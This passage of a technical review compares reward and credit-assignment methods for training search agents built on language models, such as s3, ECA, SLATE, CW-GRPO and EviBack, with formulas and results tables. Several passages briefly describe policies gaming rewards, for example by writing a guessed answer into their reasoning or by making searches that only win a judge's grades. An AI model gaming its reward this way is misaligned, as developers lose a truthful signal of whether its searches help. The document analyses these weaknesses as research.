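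s3 trained on 2,400 questions (20 updates of 120), compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1. Jiang and colleagues put the training time on the same hardware at 114 minutes for s3 and 3,780 minutes for Search-R1. The s3 figures exclude the filtering step, in which the generator had to answer every question in the pool once. Filtering only about 5,800 questions would be enough to find 2,400 hard ones.

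To compare searches fairly, Jiang and colleagues also passed the documents that Search-R1 had retrieved to the same frozen generators. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on six of the seven benchmarks used for Search-R1 (all but Bamboogle):

| Source of the documents | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Qwen2.5-14B answers | Claude 3 Haiku answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 31.3 | 34.5 | 38.9 |
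| Ordinary retrieval | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

s3 leads Search-R1 by only one to two points, so its main achievement is reaching this level with so little training. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts, answers based on Search-R1's documents scored three to four points higher than those based on s3's, with all three generators. On five medical benchmarks, with medical texts added to the corpus, s3 scored 76.6, ordinary retrieval 74.6 and Search-R1 71.8. Neither agent had trained on medical questions.

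The results depend heavily on the correctness check. With exact match as the reward, the six-benchmark average for Claude 3 Haiku fell from 58.9 to 50.5, slightly below ordinary retrieval. Among 1,000 answers that people graded, exact match marked 15.8% of the correct ones as correct, while the two-stage check marked 96.4%. Exact match would therefore give most good searches no reward, which probably explains why Park and colleagues saw so little improvement when they retrained s3 with it.

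### The likelihood of the reference answer

Like exact match, Gain Beyond RAG doesn't show which search found the decisive document, and it gives no signal when every attempt fails. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer is a finer measure, because it can rise while the model still answers wrongly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, add such a measure to the usual exact-match reward. Their method, ECA, works with a frozen copy of the current policy, which they refresh after every update. They give this copy the question *x* and the set *D* of documents retrieved so far. They then feed it the reference answer *y*\* one token at a time and record the probability it assigns to each token. The average of the logarithms over the answer's *L* tokens is the potential of the document set:

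$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi\big(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell}\big)$$

A potential of −8 corresponds to a typical probability per token of about 0.03%, and −4 to about 1.8%. Documents that give a potential closer to zero make the model more likely to produce the answer.

ECA leaves the policy's reasoning and queries out of the prompt for this measurement. Two earlier methods, IGPO and TIPS, measure the likelihood after the whole dialogue, so a policy could raise its reward by writing "the answer may be Lisbon" in its reasoning, without finding anything new. In ECA, a search changes the potential only if it adds documents. ECA's accuracy is higher than the published figures for TIPS, but TIPS had a different training set-up, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shorter prompt contributes.

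A useful search may not raise the potential straight away. One test question asks where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is. A model trained with ECA first found that the code belongs to Cabo Verde, then searched for "Cabo Verde location" and found the answer, the central Atlantic Ocean. The first passage doesn't mention the Atlantic, but the second query depended on it. Wang and colleagues therefore credit each search with the changes in potential from that search to the end of the trajectory. They compare two ways of adding up these changes, where Δ<sub>j</sub> is the change from search *j* and three is the maximum number of searches:

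$$U_k^{\text{Step}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=k}^{3}\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_j, -2, 2), \qquad U_k^{\text{Horizon}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=k}^{3}\Delta_j = \frac{\Phi(D_3)-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

ECA-Step limits each change to between −2 and 2, so that one spike can't dominate. ECA-Horizon doesn't limit the changes, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the start and end values. Suppose the potential starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after a distracting second search and then stays there. The changes are +4, −3 and 0. ECA-Step turns them into +2, −2 and 0, which sum to 0, so the first search gets no credit. ECA-Horizon gives it (−7 + 8)/6 = 1/6, because the potential ended higher than it began. The second search gets −1/3 from ECA-Step and −1/2 from ECA-Horizon.

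This score can still reward a search when every answer is wrong. Suppose eight attempts all fail, but the first search of one attempt raises the potential from −8 to −5 while the others leave it unchanged. Exact match gives all eight an advantage of zero. Under ECA, the search that raised the potential has a return of 3/6 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues split the eight attempts at random into two halves. From each return, they subtract the mean of the other half, then divide by the other half's standard deviation. They treat any standard deviation below 0.25 as 0.25 and cap the result at ±2. The other half has returns of 0, so the search scores 0.5/0.25 = 2. This is multiplied by a weight of 0.1, so the search query and the reasoning just before it get an advantage of +0.2. The first searches in the other half get −0.05 each. Tokens of the final answer get nothing from ECA, which applies only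 to searches. ECA also gives no positive credit to a search that returns no new documents.

In the 3-billion-parameter run, 3,285 of the 8,192 groups, or 40%, contained no correct answer. ECA-Horizon still produced a non-zero signal in 97.8% of them. Average exact match on the seven benchmarks came out as follows:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
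| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 |
| ECA-Step | 38.05 | 41.65 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22 | 42.62 |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others, and GiGPO also compares actions taken from similar points in different trajectories. ECA-Horizon beats GRPO by 1.03 points at 3 billion parameters and by 4.80 at 7 billion. The second figure overstates its advantage because GRPO gained almost nothing from the larger model. ECA-Horizon beats the best alternative at each size by 1.03 and 1.53 points, respectively.

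The small model's gain also depends on how credit is calculated and assigned. ECA-Step fell below plain GRPO when Wang and colleagues made any one of three changes: crediting the query but not the reasoning before it (35.27), spreading the first search's credit over the whole trajectory (36.42), or comparing each attempt with the full group, including itself (36.01). The query-only version produced a signal in 98% of the all-failure groups but still did worse than plain GRPO, so filling in the missing signal isn't enough by itself.

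Separate experiments support crediting the right search. Huang, Hou and colleagues, in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), rewarded searches for covering labelled evidence. Average F1 was 54.34, compared with 51.25 when they rewarded only the final answer. When they shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question, keeping each credit at the same search step, F1 fell to 52.22. With a second reward, based on matching the answer, shuffling lowered F1 by 3.12 points and left the model worse than one trained on the final answer alone. Neither reward is a likelihood, so these results support where ECA places credit but don't test how it measures evidence.

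### Training the retriever and the reranker

In s3 and ECA, the policy learns to write better queries for a fixed search engine. The same feedback can also train the search engine. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (*BRIDGE*, 2026) argue that when a trajectory fails because the retriever missed a document, ordinary training wrongly penalises the language model's actions.

BRIDGE trains the policy together with a small adapter on the part of the retriever that encodes queries. For each search, it considers a set of candidate documents and computes the likelihood of the reference answer *y* given each one. With *h* as the trajectory so far and ρ(*d* | *h*) as the retriever's preference for document *d*, the retriever minimises

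$$-\log \sum_{d} \rho(d \mid h)\, p(y \mid h, d)$$

Suppose the answer has probability 0.4 given document A and 0.1 given document B. If the retriever weights them equally, the weighted sum is 0.25. Shifting the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises it to 0.34, so training moves the retriever towards A. Unlike ECA, this measure includes the policy's reasoning, which is part of *h*. Including the reasoning matters less here, because all the candidates share the same *h* and the retriever can't rewrite it. The exact-match reward also trains the retriever's adapter.

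Xiao and colleagues found that training the retriever before the policy worked better than the reverse. A policy can't learn to reason from evidence until the retriever returns it. BRIDGE therefore keeps adapting the retriever to the current policy while the policy trains on what the retriever returns.

In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) take 20 candidate passages for every query in a trajectory, have the agent continue from each one separately and check whether its final answer matches the reference. A 72-billion-parameter model also scores the passages from 0 to 100 for relevance to the query. The best passage becomes a positive training example for the retriever only if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60. They then train the agent with the improved retriever, collect new queries and repeat the process, which helped in a second round but not in a third.

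Wu and colleagues' method, RRPO, trains a reranker using feedback from the generator. The reranker picks documents one at a time. After each pick, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model answers from the documents chosen so far, and the reward adds exact match, F1 and a term that is +1 if the response contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. RRPO compares this reward with what the original reranker would have earned with the same number of documents. Gain Beyond RAG makes a similar comparison, but with ordinary retrieval as the baseline. DynamicRAG, an earlier reranker, also uses a language model's outputs as feedback. Wu and colleagues class it among methods that learn from preferences between better and worse outputs.

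| System | What it trains | Feedback | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Policy and the retriever's query encoder | Likelihood of the reference answer, and exact match | 7.1 points of exact match at 3 billion parameters and 2.3 at 7 billion, over the strongest baseline |
| Agentic-R | Retriever, in alternation with the policy | Exact match after each passage, and relevance scores | 3.2 points of exact match over the next best retriever |
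| RRPO | Reranker only | Exact match, F1 and string match | 1.99 points of F1 on HotpotQA and 1.12 on AmbigNQ |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the baselines differ and BRIDGE improves two components at once. RRPO requires the fewest changes, since it leaves both the retriever and the generator as they are, but it can't recover a document that the retriever missed. Agentic-R takes a lot of computation to prepare, with 20 continuations for every query. Its ablation also suggests that answer-based feedback contributes less than the relevance scores, since removing the test of the final answer lowered the score by 1.1 points and removing the relevance scores lowered it by 1.7. REPLUG, a retriever trained on answer likelihood for ordinary single-search RAG, scored 41.78 with the same agent, against 41.74 for the general-purpose retriever E5.

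### Search quality and reasoning quality

Chroma objects that rewards based on the answer confound the quality of the search with the quality of the reasoning. Training penalises a search that found a perfect set of documents if a weak generator misreads them, and rewards a search that found nothing if a strong generator answers from memory.

Memory accounts for most of the score in s3's medical results. Claude 3 Haiku scored 65.3 with no documents, 65.1 with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, and 68.3 with s3's documents from the same corpus. The filter in s3 removes many questions that the generator can answer from memory from training, since it will usually answer them correctly with ordinary documents too. However, ordinary documents can also lead the generator to a wrong answer on such a question. The question then stays in training, and any harmless set of documents might restore the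 correct answer and earn the full reward.

ECA measures progress from the potential with no documents, so a document that confirms a fact the model can already supply gets almost no reward, even if the user needs it as a source. A passage that lists the correct name among several candidates could also raise the likelihood of the correct answer without supporting it.

Leaving the policy's reasoning out of the prompt removes only part of the confusion, because the result still depends on how well the frozen copy reads the documents. One test question is whether Horace Lawson Hunley or Ernst Ziehm lived longer. The retrieved biographies give both men's dates of birth and death, but the frozen copy has to compare the two lifespans without writing down intermediate steps. If it can't, the potential may barely change even though the evidence is complete. Wang and colleagues suggest that ECA gained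 more at 7 billion parameters because the larger model gives sharper estimates, but the weak GRPO run at that size could also explain the larger gain.

Chroma's objection seems less serious for average results than for single trajectories. The four sources of documents in the s3 table rank in the same order with all three generators. Wu and colleagues found that a reranker trained on Qwen2.5-7B's answers also improved those of Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and GPT-4o. Documents that help one model therefore tend to help others, at least on short factual questions. But whether a single answer is correct can still be misleading about the quality of the search behind it, and GRPO would update the model using that misleading result.

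### Replacing the reference answer

All these systems need a reference answer for every training question. Wu and colleagues say RRPO removes the need for expensive human annotation, but that is true only of relevance labels.

Without a reference answer, a developer could keep the design of s3 but change the comparison. The generator would still write one answer from ordinary retrieval and one from the policy's documents, and a judge would choose the better one. The policy could earn 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a user asks what a regulator decided last week. Ordinary retrieval returns an article written before the decision, so the generator answers that the case is still open. The policy finds the ruling. The two answers alone don't show which is up to date, so the judge would also need the documents and their dates.

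There is little direct evidence for such a reward, since none of s3, ECA, BRIDGE, Agentic-R and RRPO uses it. In s3, a reward based only on a language model's verdict did slightly better than the two-stage check (59.6 against 58.9), but that model was given the reference answers. WebGPT's reward needed no references, but it came from human comparisons of whole answers, so it didn't isolate the documents' contribution.

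Agentic-R offers indirect evidence that a judge's relevance scores can produce part of the improvement. After the first round of training, its retriever led E5 by about 2.6 points. When trained on only the relevance scores, without the test of the final answer, it led by about 1.5 points. The scores still depended partly on the reference answers, because Liu and colleagues gave the scoring model hints inferred from those answers using a separate prompt.

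A likelihood reward is computed from the likelihood of a specific text, so a judge's preference can't directly replace the reference answer in ECA. A stronger model could write a provisional answer after a more thorough search, and ECA could then measure how much each search raises that answer's likelihood. But if the provisional answer were wrong, training would reward the policy for finding documents that support the mistake.

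## Grading each search step

Under plain GRPO, all the searches in an attempt share one advantage, whether or not they helped. In the Search-R1 example about the fragrance Curious, the third search only confirmed information the model already had. If that attempt is the only success in a group of four, the third search gets +1.73, just like the first two. Suppose that in another attempt the model starts with the same query, finds that the singer is Britney Spears and then names the wrong town. The query gets −0.58 there, so one attempt pushes the probability of this good query up while the other pushes it down.

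When only the final answer is rewarded, every query in an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. This is the credit assignment problem. The errors in credit cancel out over many attempts, because good queries occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But it takes a lot of attempts, and each one requires several searches.

*EviBack* (2026) estimates how often failed attempts contain good searches. Its developers examined the 3,457 attempts that earned no reward in the first eight training steps of a Qwen3-1.7B model trained with Search-R1's method. They labelled 240 of these by hand and weighted the results to represent the rest. The evidence was insufficient or ambiguous in 64.5% of the failures. In 18.9%, the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong, partial or unfinished, and in 16.7%, the answer was correct but exact match had rejected it. So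 more than a third of the failures weren't caused by the search.

An LLM judge can grade each round of reasoning and search. A method called SLATE uses these grades as the reward for the search steps, while CW-GRPO uses them to determine how much of an attempt's outcome advantage each round receives.

### The grade as the reward

Samarinas, Chang and Zamani introduced SLATE in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (February 2026). They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on the same two data sets and copy of Wikipedia as Search-R1.

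At each step, SLATE samples five alternative next steps rather than five complete attempts. The policy writes all five from the same prefix, which is everything in the attempt so far. Each candidate consists of some reasoning followed by either a query or a final answer. The judge, Gemma3-27B, grades all five, and the program computes GRPO advantages among them. The program then draws one candidate at random, favouring those with higher advantages, runs that candidate's search and adds the results to the prefix. The process repeats for at most four actions.

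The judge explains its verdict and then gives −1, 0 or +1 for the reasoning and another −1, 0 or +1 for the query or answer. At step *t*, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{\text{think}} + r_{\text{query}} & \text{if the candidate searches} \\[4pt] r_{\text{think}} + r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\cdot\dfrac{4-t}{4} & \text{if the candidate answers} \end{cases}$$

To grade an answer, the judge compares the candidate's answer with the reference answer, so SLATE needs a reference answer for every training question. The judge accepts a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and it can give a partly correct answer 0 instead of −1.

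The last term is a small bonus for answering early. Suppose at step 2, four candidates search and get the best grades, for a total of 2 each. The fifth gives a correct answer with good reasoning and gets 2.05. The mean is 2.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the answer gets an advantage of +2 and each search gets −0.5. Samarinas and colleagues intended this effect, because otherwise the policy could keep collecting good grades for needless searches. But the bonus also favours a correct guess from memory at the first step, unless the judge marks down the reasoning behind it.

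In SLATE, the correctness of the answer affects the reward only for candidates that give an answer. The judge sets a search's entire reward when the policy proposes the search, regardless of what happens later in the attempt. SLATE can therefore learn from questions that the policy never answers correctly, while ordinary GRPO with exact match learns nothing from them. EviBack examines a run in which 353 of 512 groups contained no success. However, the judge's scores alone determine which searches SLATE's policy learns to make.

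### Grading a query before it runs

Samarinas and colleagues write that the query grade takes the retrieved documents into account, but the judge has only the documents from earlier steps. Their algorithm runs the search after the judge has graded all five candidates, and it runs only one of the five queries. The judge's prompt has slots for the context, the reasoning and the query, but none for new results, so the judge has to predict whether a query will find something useful.

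The judge would probably give +1 to a precise query for a fact that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia doesn't contain, and it could give 0 or −1 to a clumsy query that retrieves the decisive passage. Its prompt also describes a good query as one that has "appropriate keywords" and combines several relevant terms. CW-GRPO uses a retriever from the same family, E5, with the same copy of Wikipedia, but its instructions to the policy require complete questions and forbid keywords. At least one of these guidelines is probably wrong for E5. Because the judge never sees the search results, it can't determine which, and training will reinforce its preference either way.

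Because SLATE grades before searching, it runs one search per step, whereas five complete attempts would run five. But it makes two judge calls per candidate, or up to 40 per question.

### What the variance proof assumes

Samarinas and colleagues support their sampling method with a proof. Suppose that an attempt has *T* steps and that its total reward is the sum of the step rewards, *R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>. With complete attempts, the advantage applied to step *t* depends on luck at all *T* steps. With a shared prefix, it depends only on step *t*. For groups of size *G*, the variances of the two advantages are

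$$\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\Big)\mathrm{Var}[R] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_t \mid \text{prefix})\big]$$

If four steps have independent rewards, each with a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 4. In groups of five, the advantage has a variance of 3.2 with complete attempts and 0.8 with a shared prefix, which matches the theorem's fourfold reduction for four steps.

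The proof that sharing a prefix never increases the variance assumes only that a high reward at one step isn't associated with lower rewards later. The full reduction by a factor of *T* also requires the step rewards to be independent of one another, given the prefix, and to vary by about the same amount at every step.

It is hard to believe that the choice of query is independent of later rewards in a search task, since a good first query is valuable because it makes the later steps easier. SLATE loses nothing by ignoring later rewards only if the choice of query doesn't affect them. Otherwise, part of the reduction in variance comes from discarding information about which queries lead to correct answers. Samarinas and colleagues accept that the judge may be wrong about how much a step contributes, and they expect this bias to be small if the judge is well calibrated, but they don't measure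 it. They could do so by continuing from each of the five candidates to a final answer and checking whether the candidates with better grades lead to correct answers more often.

The proof also leaves out the division by the standard deviation that SLATE uses in training. After this division, the advantages in a group have a standard deviation of 1 with either method, unless all the rewards are equal. A shared prefix then helps by making more of the advantage reflect the step itself, not by making the advantage vary less.

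### What the judge adds

The ablation separates the judge from the sampling method. These are the average exact-match scores of the 7-billion-parameter model on the four benchmarks that require chaining several facts:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.361 |
| Shared prefix, exact match at the final step only | 0.368 |
| Shared prefix, without judge rewards | 0.377 |
| Complete attempts, with judge rewards | 0.390 |
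| SLATE in full | 0.401 |

The judge's grades account for more of the gain than the sampling method does. Adding the grades to complete attempts, with no shared prefix, gives 0.029 of the total 0.040 improvement over Search-R1. This is plausible because, when exact match is the only reward, a candidate that searches has no answer to check, so sampling candidates from a shared prefix leaves little to compare.

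Samarinas and colleagues describe both the second and third rows of the table as a shared prefix with only an exact-match reward, yet the scores differ by 0.009. Either the description omits a difference between the two versions, or scores can change by roughly 0.009 between runs. In the second case, the 0.011 that SLATE gains from its shared prefix could be noise too. The judge's contribution, between 0.024 and 0.033, is more convincing.

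Across all seven benchmarks, SLATE scored 0.461 at 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.431 for Search-R1. The gap is much larger at 3 billion parameters, 0.396 against 0.303, partly because this comparison uses the weaker of Search-R1's two models at that size. The better one scored 0.325. On Bamboogle, the weaker model scored 0.088, barely more than ordinary RAG, so it had hardly learned to chain searches.

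StepSearch is a stronger baseline at this size. According to Samarinas and colleagues, it trains with PPO, rewards each search for new information, measured by word overlap with the gold documents, and penalizes redundant results. On the four multi-step benchmarks, SLATE beats StepSearch by an average of three points at 3 billion parameters and four at 7 billion. SLATE does this without gold documents, but the two methods used different training questions, so the gap may not come only from replacing word overlap with a judge.

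### The grade as a share of the credit

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, April 2026) presents CW-GRPO, which samples four complete attempts per question and computes the usual advantages from exact match. The judge's grades only change how much of each attempt's advantage each of its search rounds receives.

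The judge, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question and the attempt up to the current round, including the documents that the latest query returned, but not the reference answer. It gives two grades, each 0 or 1. The retrieval grade is 1 if the documents contain relevant information that no earlier round had found. The reasoning grade is 1 if the reasoning follows from the documents retrieved so far and the query targets something still missing. A round counts as contributing only if both grades are 1.

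Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be 1 for a contributing round and 0 for any other. For a successful attempt with *n* search rounds and an outcome advantage *A*, round *t* gets

$$A_t = A \cdot n \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha p_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha p_j}}$$

The sharpness α controls how strongly the credit concentrates on the contributing rounds. Suppose three search rounds have grades of 1, 0 and 0, the sharpness is 1 and the outcome advantage is 1. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 4.72. The first round's share is 0.576, and multiplying by the number of rounds, 3, gives it an advantage of about 1.73. The other two get about 0.64 each. The average is still 1, so the weighting redistributes the credit without increasing it. The final answer always keeps the original advantage.

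At a sharpness of 1, a useless round still gets almost two thirds of what plain GRPO would give it. For their main results, Wang, Xi and colleagues used infinite sharpness, which gives the three rounds 3, 0 and 0. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the useless rounds. If no round in a successful attempt contributes, the formula gives every round the same share, as plain GRPO does. A correct guess would therefore still reinforce the searches before it.

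The rounds of a failed attempt also get equal shares. Wang, Xi and colleagues argue that a failure usually can't be blamed on a particular round. A query that looks redundant may have been checking ambiguous evidence, and a search that finds nothing may have failed because the corpus lacks the fact. This argument is reasonable, but equal shares leave half of the original problem unsolved, because the good first query about Curious still gets −0.58 if the attempt later goes wrong. And if all four attempts fail, there is no credit to divide, however good some of the searches were.

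The restriction also limits the harm from wrong grades. In SLATE, a wrong grade can make training discourage a good search, whereas in CW-GRPO it can only move credit between rounds of an attempt that reached the correct answer. A CW-GRPO policy can't raise its outcome reward by writing searches just to get high grades from the judge, although such searches can still get a larger share of the credit when the answer is right.

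### How well the judge was calibrated

Wang, Xi and colleagues checked the judge on 97 search rounds from successful attempts by a model trained with ordinary GRPO. One person labelled each round and recorded how confident they were. The judge agreed with this person on 87 of the 89 rounds they were sure about and 6 of the other 8, or about 96% overall. Since 58 of the 97 rounds met both criteria, a judge that approved every round would have agreed on only about 60%.

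The 96% agreement is good, but with only 97 rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. Wang, Xi and colleagues repeatedly revised the criteria to remove ambiguities and don't describe a separate set of rounds for the final check, so the criteria may fit these 97 especially well. Only one person judged each round, so it is unclear how often two people would agree. All the rounds came from successful attempts. That suits CW-GRPO, which uses the grades only in those attempts, but the 96% can't be carried over to a method such as SLATE, which also grades steps that lead to wrong answers.

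The labels support the idea behind the method. In attempts with two search rounds, 17 of 20 rounds met both criteria. With three rounds it was 18 of 30, and with four or more it was 18 of 42. Longer attempts contain a larger share of searches that contribute nothing, so dividing credit equally should do more harm in those attempts. However, during training only about 14% of the rounds in successful attempts received no credit, so for most rounds the judge's verdict was favourable or made no difference.

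Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of which ran the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs for plain GRPO. Wang, Xi and colleagues report that training took a third longer, but total GPU-hours rose by about two thirds.

### How much a 1.5-point gain means

CW-GRPO was tested on 400 questions that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had failed to answer. Each model was instructed to use only retrieved documents and common sense. Each model answered every question four times, and the scores below are the percentages of exact matches.

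| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 29.88 | 21.00 |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 30.19 | 21.06 |
| MT-PPO, with step rewards | 29.19 | 22.19 |
| CW-GRPO | 31.38 | 22.31 |

On Qwen3-8B, CW-GRPO gets 502 of 1,600 answers correct and GRPO gets 478, a difference of 1.5 points. If the answers were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, which increases the uncertainty, but testing both models on the same questions reduces it, so a question-by-question comparison would be more informative. On Qwen3-1.7B, CW-GRPO gets 357 answers correct and MT-PPO gets 355, which is no evidence of a difference.

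The results for different values of α are also noisy. The overall score is 29.88 with α at 0 (plain GRPO), then 29.69, 30.63, 30.50 and 31.38 with α at 1, 3, 5 and infinity. On Natural Questions, the corresponding scores are 33.5, 27.0, 33.0, 27.0 and 35.5. A small sample explains these jumps more easily than the steady change in α does, since the overall averages imply that only 50 of the 400 questions come from that data set. The main result also uses whichever of the four positive values of α scored best on the same test questions.

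Removing either of the judge's grades lowered the score below plain GRPO's, to 29.19 without the retrieval grade and 28.56 without the reasoning grade. If these differences are real, dividing credit using only one grade is worse than dividing it equally, but they are as uncertain as the main result. At most, the experiment supports the claim that reweighting didn't hurt and may have helped a little. Repeating the training with several random seeds would be more informative than trying further variations on a single run.

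### Letting the policy grade itself

The policy can also grade its own search steps, without an external judge. In *Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy must follow every search with a written assessment of the results and a score from 0 to 10. The software replies with a fixed message that depends only on the score. After a low score, for instance, the message is an instruction to ignore the results and search again with a different query.

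The scores also rescale the outcome advantage. For each search, the program computes how far its score *z* lies from the attempt's average, in standard deviations, and calls this $\tilde z$. The advantage is then multiplied by

$$1 + \Big(0.1 + 0.4\cdot\frac{z}{10}\Big)\,\tilde z$$

with a floor just above zero. Three searches with scores of 9, 5 and 1 get multipliers of about 1.56, 1 and 0.83. If the policy gives every search a 10, each score equals the average and all the multipliers are 1, so uniform praise achieves nothing.

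Unlike CW-GRPO, this method also rescales the advantages of failed attempts. If the attempt above fails with an advantage of −1, the search with the score of 9 gets −1.56 and the one with the score of 1 gets −0.83. Shu and colleagues see this as a penalty for misplaced confidence. It does penalize inflated scores, but it also penalizes the best search most if the policy found the right document, scored it accurately and then misread it.

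The ablation suggests that writing the assessments matters far more than rescaling to redistribute the credit. On the four multi-step benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model scored 41.0 with the full method, 39.8 without the rescaling and 33.5 without the assessments. The 1.2-point gain from rescaling is doubtful, because another experiment in the same paper gives 40.1 for the same default settings. The policy also needed 2,000 example trajectories from a larger model to learn the format, and scored only 17.1 without them.

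*ReSeek* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also has the policy assess its search results, but rewards the assessment itself. After each search, the policy writes "Yes" or "No" to say whether the results are useful. A reranker scores the results against the reference answer, and "Yes" is correct if the score is above 0.7. The policy gets 0.3 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for rejecting useful results and −0.6 for accepting useless ones. It gets another 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference.

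This reward grades how well the policy judges its search results, not how useful the searches are. A useless search followed by "No" earns as much as a useful one followed by "Yes". Three useless searches with correct verdicts earn 0.9 before any discount for later steps, nearly as much as a correct answer. Comparing passages with the reference answer also fails on intermediate steps. A passage that links Curious to Britney Spears has little in common with "McComb, Mississippi", so the reranker could mark "No" as the correct verdict on a document the policy needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for long chains of evidence. Across eight benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.288 with exact match as the only reward, 0.297 when it also had to write verdicts, and 0.312 when it was rewarded for them.

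### Using the judge only when every attempt fails

*EviBack* uses a judge only for the groups in which CW-GRPO can do nothing. If at least one of eight attempts gives an exact match, training proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the judge (GLM-4.7-Flash) reads the evidence gathered over each whole attempt, without seeing the reference answer, and classifies that evidence as sufficient, insufficient or ambiguous. If it is sufficient or ambiguous, a second stage uses the reference answer to refine the judge's own answer.

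An attempt earns 0.1 unless the evidence is insufficient, plus up to 0.1 depending on how well the judge's answer from that evidence matches the reference. If two of the eight attempts earn the full 0.2 and the other six earn nothing, their normalised advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58 respectively. EviBack multiplies these by 0.1, giving about +0.17 and −0.06. It scales after normalising because normalisation would cancel any earlier scaling.

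The two stages prevent the reference answer from biasing the judge. When EviBack's developers let the second stage overturn a verdict of "insufficient", the judge identified only about 70% of the cases with insufficient evidence in a test of 128. Because the judge had the reference answer, it could accept a document that contained the right name even though nothing connected the name to the question.

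GPT-5.5 developed the judge's prompts automatically. It divided recorded attempts into development and test sets, labelled their evidence, tried different prompts and workflows, and kept the version that performed best under fixed criteria. This process produced the two-stage design. It saves much manual work, but it measures the judge against GPT-5.5's labels, so any mistake that GPT-5.5 makes consistently becomes part of the standard. EviBack reports higher F1 than Search-R1 for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Since EviBack gives every search in an attempt the same credit, these gains come from learning from failed groups rather than distinguishing good searches from bad ones.

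Step grades can also serve to select training data instead of acting as a reward, as in SRR-Judge.

### Step grades without reference answers

The methods differ in what they grade and in what the grader needs to know:

| Method | What gets the grade | Grader | Labels needed for this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE | Reasoning and query, before the search runs | Gemma3-27B | None |
| CW-GRPO | Reasoning and search results in each round | gpt-oss-120b | None |
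| Evaluate-as-Action | Results of each search | The policy | None |
| EviBack | All the evidence in an attempt | GLM-4.7-Flash | Reference answer, in the second stage |
| ReSeek | The policy's verdict on its results | Reranker | Reference answer |
| StepSearch | Results of each search | Word-overlap formula | Gold documents |

SLATE, CW-GRPO, Evaluate-as-Action and the first stage of EviBack could grade the searches for a question that nobody has answered. But all four methods also check the final answer against a reference, and that check would need a replacement.

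Without a reference answer, SLATE could keep its search grades, which never depended on one, but a judge would have to grade the final answer from the retrieved documents alone. If Gemma graded both the searches and the answer, one model would supply the entire reward, and nothing in training would reveal whether it wrongly favored a certain kind of query. CW-GRPO could compute its outcome advantage from a judge's comparison of the four final answers and treat those above the group's average as successes. A different model should make that comparison, since a judge that misreads a document when grading a round would probably misread it again when grading the answer. Evaluate-as-Action depends most on the outcome reward, because nothing else discourages the policy from overrating its own searches.

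If SLATE showed its judge the search results, the judge would not have to guess when grading queries. SLATE would then have to run all five queries at each step, but the judge could also quote the new information it found in the results, and a program could check those quotes, as in Chroma's method.

A developer could also mix in some questions with known answers and hide those answers from the step judge. If attempts with good step grades no longer succeed more often than attempts with bad ones, the grades have stopped measuring progress towards the answer. People would still need to label new rounds during training, because the policy's searches change. The 97 rounds used to check CW-GRPO's judge came from a model trained without the judge, so they can't show whether it still grades accurately after a policy has trained on its grades for 200 steps.

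## Rubrics for questions with no single right answer

The methods that grade search steps still need a reference for the final answer, but there is none for a long report on an open question. Two good reports on whether a city should switch its buses to hydrogen may make opposite recommendations and have little wording in common. Developers therefore split the judgement into smaller ones by attaching a rubric to each question. A judge marks the report on each criterion, and a program averages the marks.

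### From marks to a reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, write the reward for a report *y* on a question *x* as

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here *r*<sub>k</sub> is a criterion, *w*<sub>k</sub> is its weight, and *J* is the judge's mark, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. A rubric for the question about buses might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
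|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lifetime cost with that of battery buses | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reports results from cities that have tried hydrogen buses | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explains what refuelling would require | 1 | 0 | 0 |

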